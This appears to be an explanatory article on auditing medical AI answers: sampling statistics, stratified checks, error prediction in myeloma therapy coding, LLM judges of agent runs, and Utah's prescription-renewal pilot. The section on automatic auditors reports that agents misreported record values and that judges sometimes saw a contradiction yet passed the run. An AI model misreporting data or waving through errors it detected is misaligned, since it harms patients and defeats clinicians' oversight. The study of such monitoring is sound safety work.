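Serious errors are rarer than errors overall, so finding one takes more checks. If 2% of accepted answers are wrong and a fifth of those errors are serious, checking 100 accepted answers gives a 33% chance of including a serious error. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 750 checks.

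A large service could manage that. At GPT-4o's exam threshold, clinicians would review 283 of every 1,000 questions. Checking one in 20 of the 717 accepted answers would add 36 reviews, so a service with 1,000 questions a day would reach 750 checks in three weeks. This random audit would measure how often deferral misses errors, but it would catch, on average, less than one of the 14 errors accepted each day.

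### Checking suspicious answers more often

A clinic finds more errors per check if it looks at suspicious answers first, but the error rate in such a sample is higher than the rate among all accepted answers. Stratified sampling corrects for this. The clinic divides accepted answers into groups, checks a larger share of the suspicious group, and weights each group's error rate by the number of accepted answers in that group.

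*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about European Society of Cardiology (ESC) guidelines. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into single factual claims and compared them with retrieved guideline passages. The system rewrote the claims that GPT-4.1-mini refuted, and accepted the rest. Acceptance depended on GPT-4.1-mini's check, not on GPT-5.4's confidence, so the study doesn't measure how many errors a confidence threshold would let through.

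The researchers gave a second judge, GPT-5.4, 300 claims that the verifier had marked as supported, along with the same passages. GPT-5.4 disputed 11 of them. A practising internist then judged those 11 and 89 of the other 289, chosen at random, without seeing either model's verdict.

| Group | Claims in group | Checked by expert | Wrong | Error rate | Implied errors in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
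| Disputed by second judge | 11 | 11 | 3 | 27.3% | 3 |
| Not disputed | 289 | 89 | 2 | 2.2% | 6.5 |
| All | 300 | 100 | 5 | 3.2% (weighted) | 9.5 |

Without weighting, the error rate would be 5%. But disputed claims make up 11% of the claims that the expert checked and only 3.7% of the 300. Each undisputed claim in the sample stands for 289/89, or about 3.25, claims, so the two errors there stand for 6.5. Adding the three disputed errors gives 9.5 out of 300, or 3.2%. (Masimov and colleagues write that the unweighted figure would overstate the rate about threefold, but 5% is only about 1.6 times 3.2%.)

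The confidence interval is 0.7% to 6.7%. The upper end may be too low, because the estimate depends heavily on two errors among 89 claims, and the interval for that group alone extends to 7.8%. Two of the five errors were the same mistake in different answers, a heart rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. The sample also left out claims that the system accepted but the verifier could neither support nor refute.

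Weighting also makes the second judge look less useful. It disputed three of the five errors that the expert found, but in the weighted count that is three of about 9.5, or roughly a third. Finding that share by reviewing 3.7% of the claims is still far better than random checks would manage, but the judge would miss most of the errors.

A low error rate per claim can also mean a fairly high one per answer. The researchers ran each question 12 times, and the system accepted 14,274 claims across the resulting 1,920 answers. At an error rate of 3.2%, about 450 of those claims would be wrong, or roughly one for every four answers. Masimov and colleagues report genuine errors in only 1.7% of final answers, but that figure counts only claims the verifier still refuted at the end. Like the clinic's deferral records, it leaves out errors in claims the system accepted. All five errors in the sample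 were small departures from the guideline, such as a recommendation stated too strongly, and none was invented.

### Predicting the errors that remain

A clinic could also predict the errors in unreviewed cases from reviewed cases of the same kind. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested this outside question answering in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*. GPT-5-mini read the treatment histories of 136 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Each time a patient's drugs changed, it decided whether a new line of therapy, or stage of treatment, had begun. Clinicians had already decided every case, so the researchers could simulate a partial review and still count the errors it missed.

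Their method doesn't use the model's own confidence. It groups the decisions by the kind of drug change and by what the model decided, and counts how often clinicians overturned the model in each group. The estimated chance that a decision is wrong is

(e + 4π)/(n + 4)

where n is the number of reviewed decisions in the group, e is the number that clinicians overturned, and π is a starting estimate based on how consistently clinicians decide changes of that kind. If π is 0.2 and clinicians overturned one of ten decisions, the estimate is 1.8/14, or 13%. With ten overturned out of 100, it is 10.4%, close to the observed rate. The method combines these estimates into a chance that each unreviewed patient's history contains an error, adds up those chances and divides by the total number of patients.

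In each round, clinicians reviewed the seven patients whose decisions had the least support. They had to review 44.6% of patients to bring the remaining error down to 5%, compared with 62.2% when they reviewed patients in order of the model's self-reported confidence and 81.9% in random order. This 5% is a share of all patients, reviewed or not. As a share of unreviewed patients, the equivalent of selective risk, it is about 9%.

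The predicted error was somewhat too high, which is safer than too low. It fell to 5% after clinicians had reviewed a median of 56% of patients, although the true error had reached 5% at 42%. The prediction based on the model's self-reported confidence was much worse and didn't fall below 5% until clinicians had reviewed 84% of patients. It was too pessimistic even though the model's ratings were high, because the ratings for each patient's decisions were multiplied together. The average patient had nearly six decisions, and six ratings of 0.9 multiply to 0.53, which implies a 47% chance of an error.

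If a clinic had used the new method to decide when to stop, the true error would have been about 2%, and it never exceeded 5% in 100 simulated groups. This is limited reassurance, because each group of 100 patients was drawn from the same 136.

The method worked because the errors were of recognisable kinds. Changes involving a stem cell transplant and the high-dose drug that goes with it made up 8.7% of decisions but 34% of errors. Medical questions are harder to group, and a wrong answer that resembles many correct ones would get a low predicted risk. Oni and colleagues could check their predictions because they had the right decision for every patient, whereas a clinic would need to audit a random sample of answers to check its own.

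### Testing an automatic auditor

An automatic judge could check every accepted answer cheaply, but a clinic would have to know how many errors it misses. Ghafouri (2026) measured this in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, using runs in which AI agents looked up laboratory results and placed orders in a simulated health record system, so this study isn't about question answering either. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one known error, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold change in dose or a skipped laboratory check.

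Six open-weight models judged the correct and faulty runs separately. Their score was the share of faulty runs they flagged minus the share of matching correct runs they flagged, so a judge that flags everything scores zero. When given only the final answer, the judges scored about zero and flagged 56% of the correct runs. They scored 0.75 when they were also given the agent's actions, its reasoning and the system's responses. Someone auditing medical answers would probably need the patient's record and the source documents as well as the answer.

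The judges had the most trouble with values that the agent misreported from the record. A majority of judges flagged only 35% of these errors. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge had identified the contradiction but passed the run anyway. MedGemma, the only judge with medical training, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none. The best single judge scored 0.81, and combining all six raised the score only to about 0.85 because they tended to miss the same errors. Adding a checker with fixed rules to the majority vote helped more, raising the share of planted errors found from 87% to 97%.

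False alarms are a problem when real errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs were faulty, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be real. In principle, a clinic can correct for this. If a judge flags a share s of wrong answers and a share a of right ones, and flags a share f overall, the true error rate is

p = (f − a)/(s − a)

One of the two best judges flagged 85% of faulty runs and 3% of correct ones. If 2% of a clinic's accepted answers were wrong, a judge with those rates would flag 4.6% of them, and the formula would correctly give 2%. But if the judge's false alarm rate on the clinic's own answers were 4%, it would flag 5.6%, and the clinic would estimate an error rate of 3.2% if it still assumed 3% false alarms. A small mistake in the assumed false alarm rate can therefore make the estimated error rate far too high or too low. An automatic judge is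 more useful for choosing which answers a clinician should check, as in the ESC study.

A clinic could test human auditors too, by planting a few known wrong answers in each batch. But these errors can't measure how often an auditor makes the same mistakes as the model, because a person or a program introduced them deliberately.

### When the reviewer is wrong too

An audit counts only the errors that the reviewer recognises. A clinician who learned the same outdated guideline as the model will mark an answer based on it as correct, and an automatic judge, like a second model, can share the model's errors. In the ESC study, the second judge was the same model that had written the answers.

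Reading the model's answer first can also lead a reviewer to accept it. In the ChatGPT-4o trial, physicians seem to have got about 62% of flawed cases right. An auditor who caught errors at that rate would report a true error rate of 2% as 1.2%. Having the auditor answer the question before seeing the model's answer, as in Strong and colleagues' pilot, should reduce this bias. This is more practical for a few dozen audited answers a day than for every answer the system gives.

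Wrongly rejecting correct answers matters just as much as missing wrong ones. If a reviewer rejects 2% of correct answers, a true error rate of 2% looks like almost 4%. Experts can disagree far more than 2% of the time on hard questions, as the two radiologists who labelled RadSaFE-200 did.

Masimov and colleagues relied on one internist to review the claims marked wrong in their own audit. The audit cleared another 235 claims that the verifier had refuted, but the second judge also refuted 113 of these. The two models may have made the same mistake, or the audit may have missed some real errors.

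Two clinicians could mark each audited answer independently, and the clinic could report the error rate as a range. If both rejected the same eight of 500 answers and only one rejected another 12, the range would be 1.6% to 4%. That range would be too low if both clinicians had learned the same falsehood.

The patient's outcome can settle some disputes between experts, but often only after months. A patient who is told that a headache is harmless may learn of a tumour half a year later at another hospital, after the clinic has replaced the model. A good outcome doesn't prove that the answer was right, because many patients recover despite bad advice.

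### After the patient has the answer

Even a reviewer who recognizes every error can find one only after the answer has been released. Suppose a service releases 700 answers a day, one in 1,000 contains the same dangerous mistake, and clinicians check 20 a day at random. They would need about 150 days to have a 95% chance of finding the mistake, and about 105 patients would receive it in that time. Checking 40 a day would halve both numbers.

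After finding one such error, the clinic can search its records for similar questions, contact the patients who got the same answer, and send future questions of that kind to a clinician. This works best if confident errors cluster, as Lakkaraju and colleagues assumed in their search for unknown unknowns. The clinic would learn little from an isolated error about where to look next.

### What deployed services publish

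No deployed medical question-answering service appears to publish audits of the answers it releases without review. The closest case is a pilot in Utah, where Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the system sends uncertain cases to physicians. For the rest, Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any prescription goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then handles that group on its own unless its rules call for a clinician.

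The first stage audits every case that the system would accept. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that, over five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The other 9% is not an error rate, because in those cases physicians wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Physicians considered 31% of the escalations overcautious.

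An early status update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that no one had reported a serious safety incident, and that the disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". The company supplied the analyses behind that rating. Physicians were still approving every prescription, so the update can't show how the system performs without them.

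Utah has part of what it needs to audit unreviewed prescription renewals. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports with the numbers of accepted and denied requests, physicians' agreement rates and excerpts from a random sample of cases. The state told Reason that it was also exploring a role for third-party auditors (*Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment*, 2026).

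The small number of completed renewals may be the harder problem. From January to September, the service received 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to state data that Nonalgorithmic cites. If independent physicians had checked 600 completed renewals and found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as one in 200. To show that the rate was below one in 1,000, they would need to check about 3,000 renewals and find no serious errors, and the service received fewer requests than that in those nine months.
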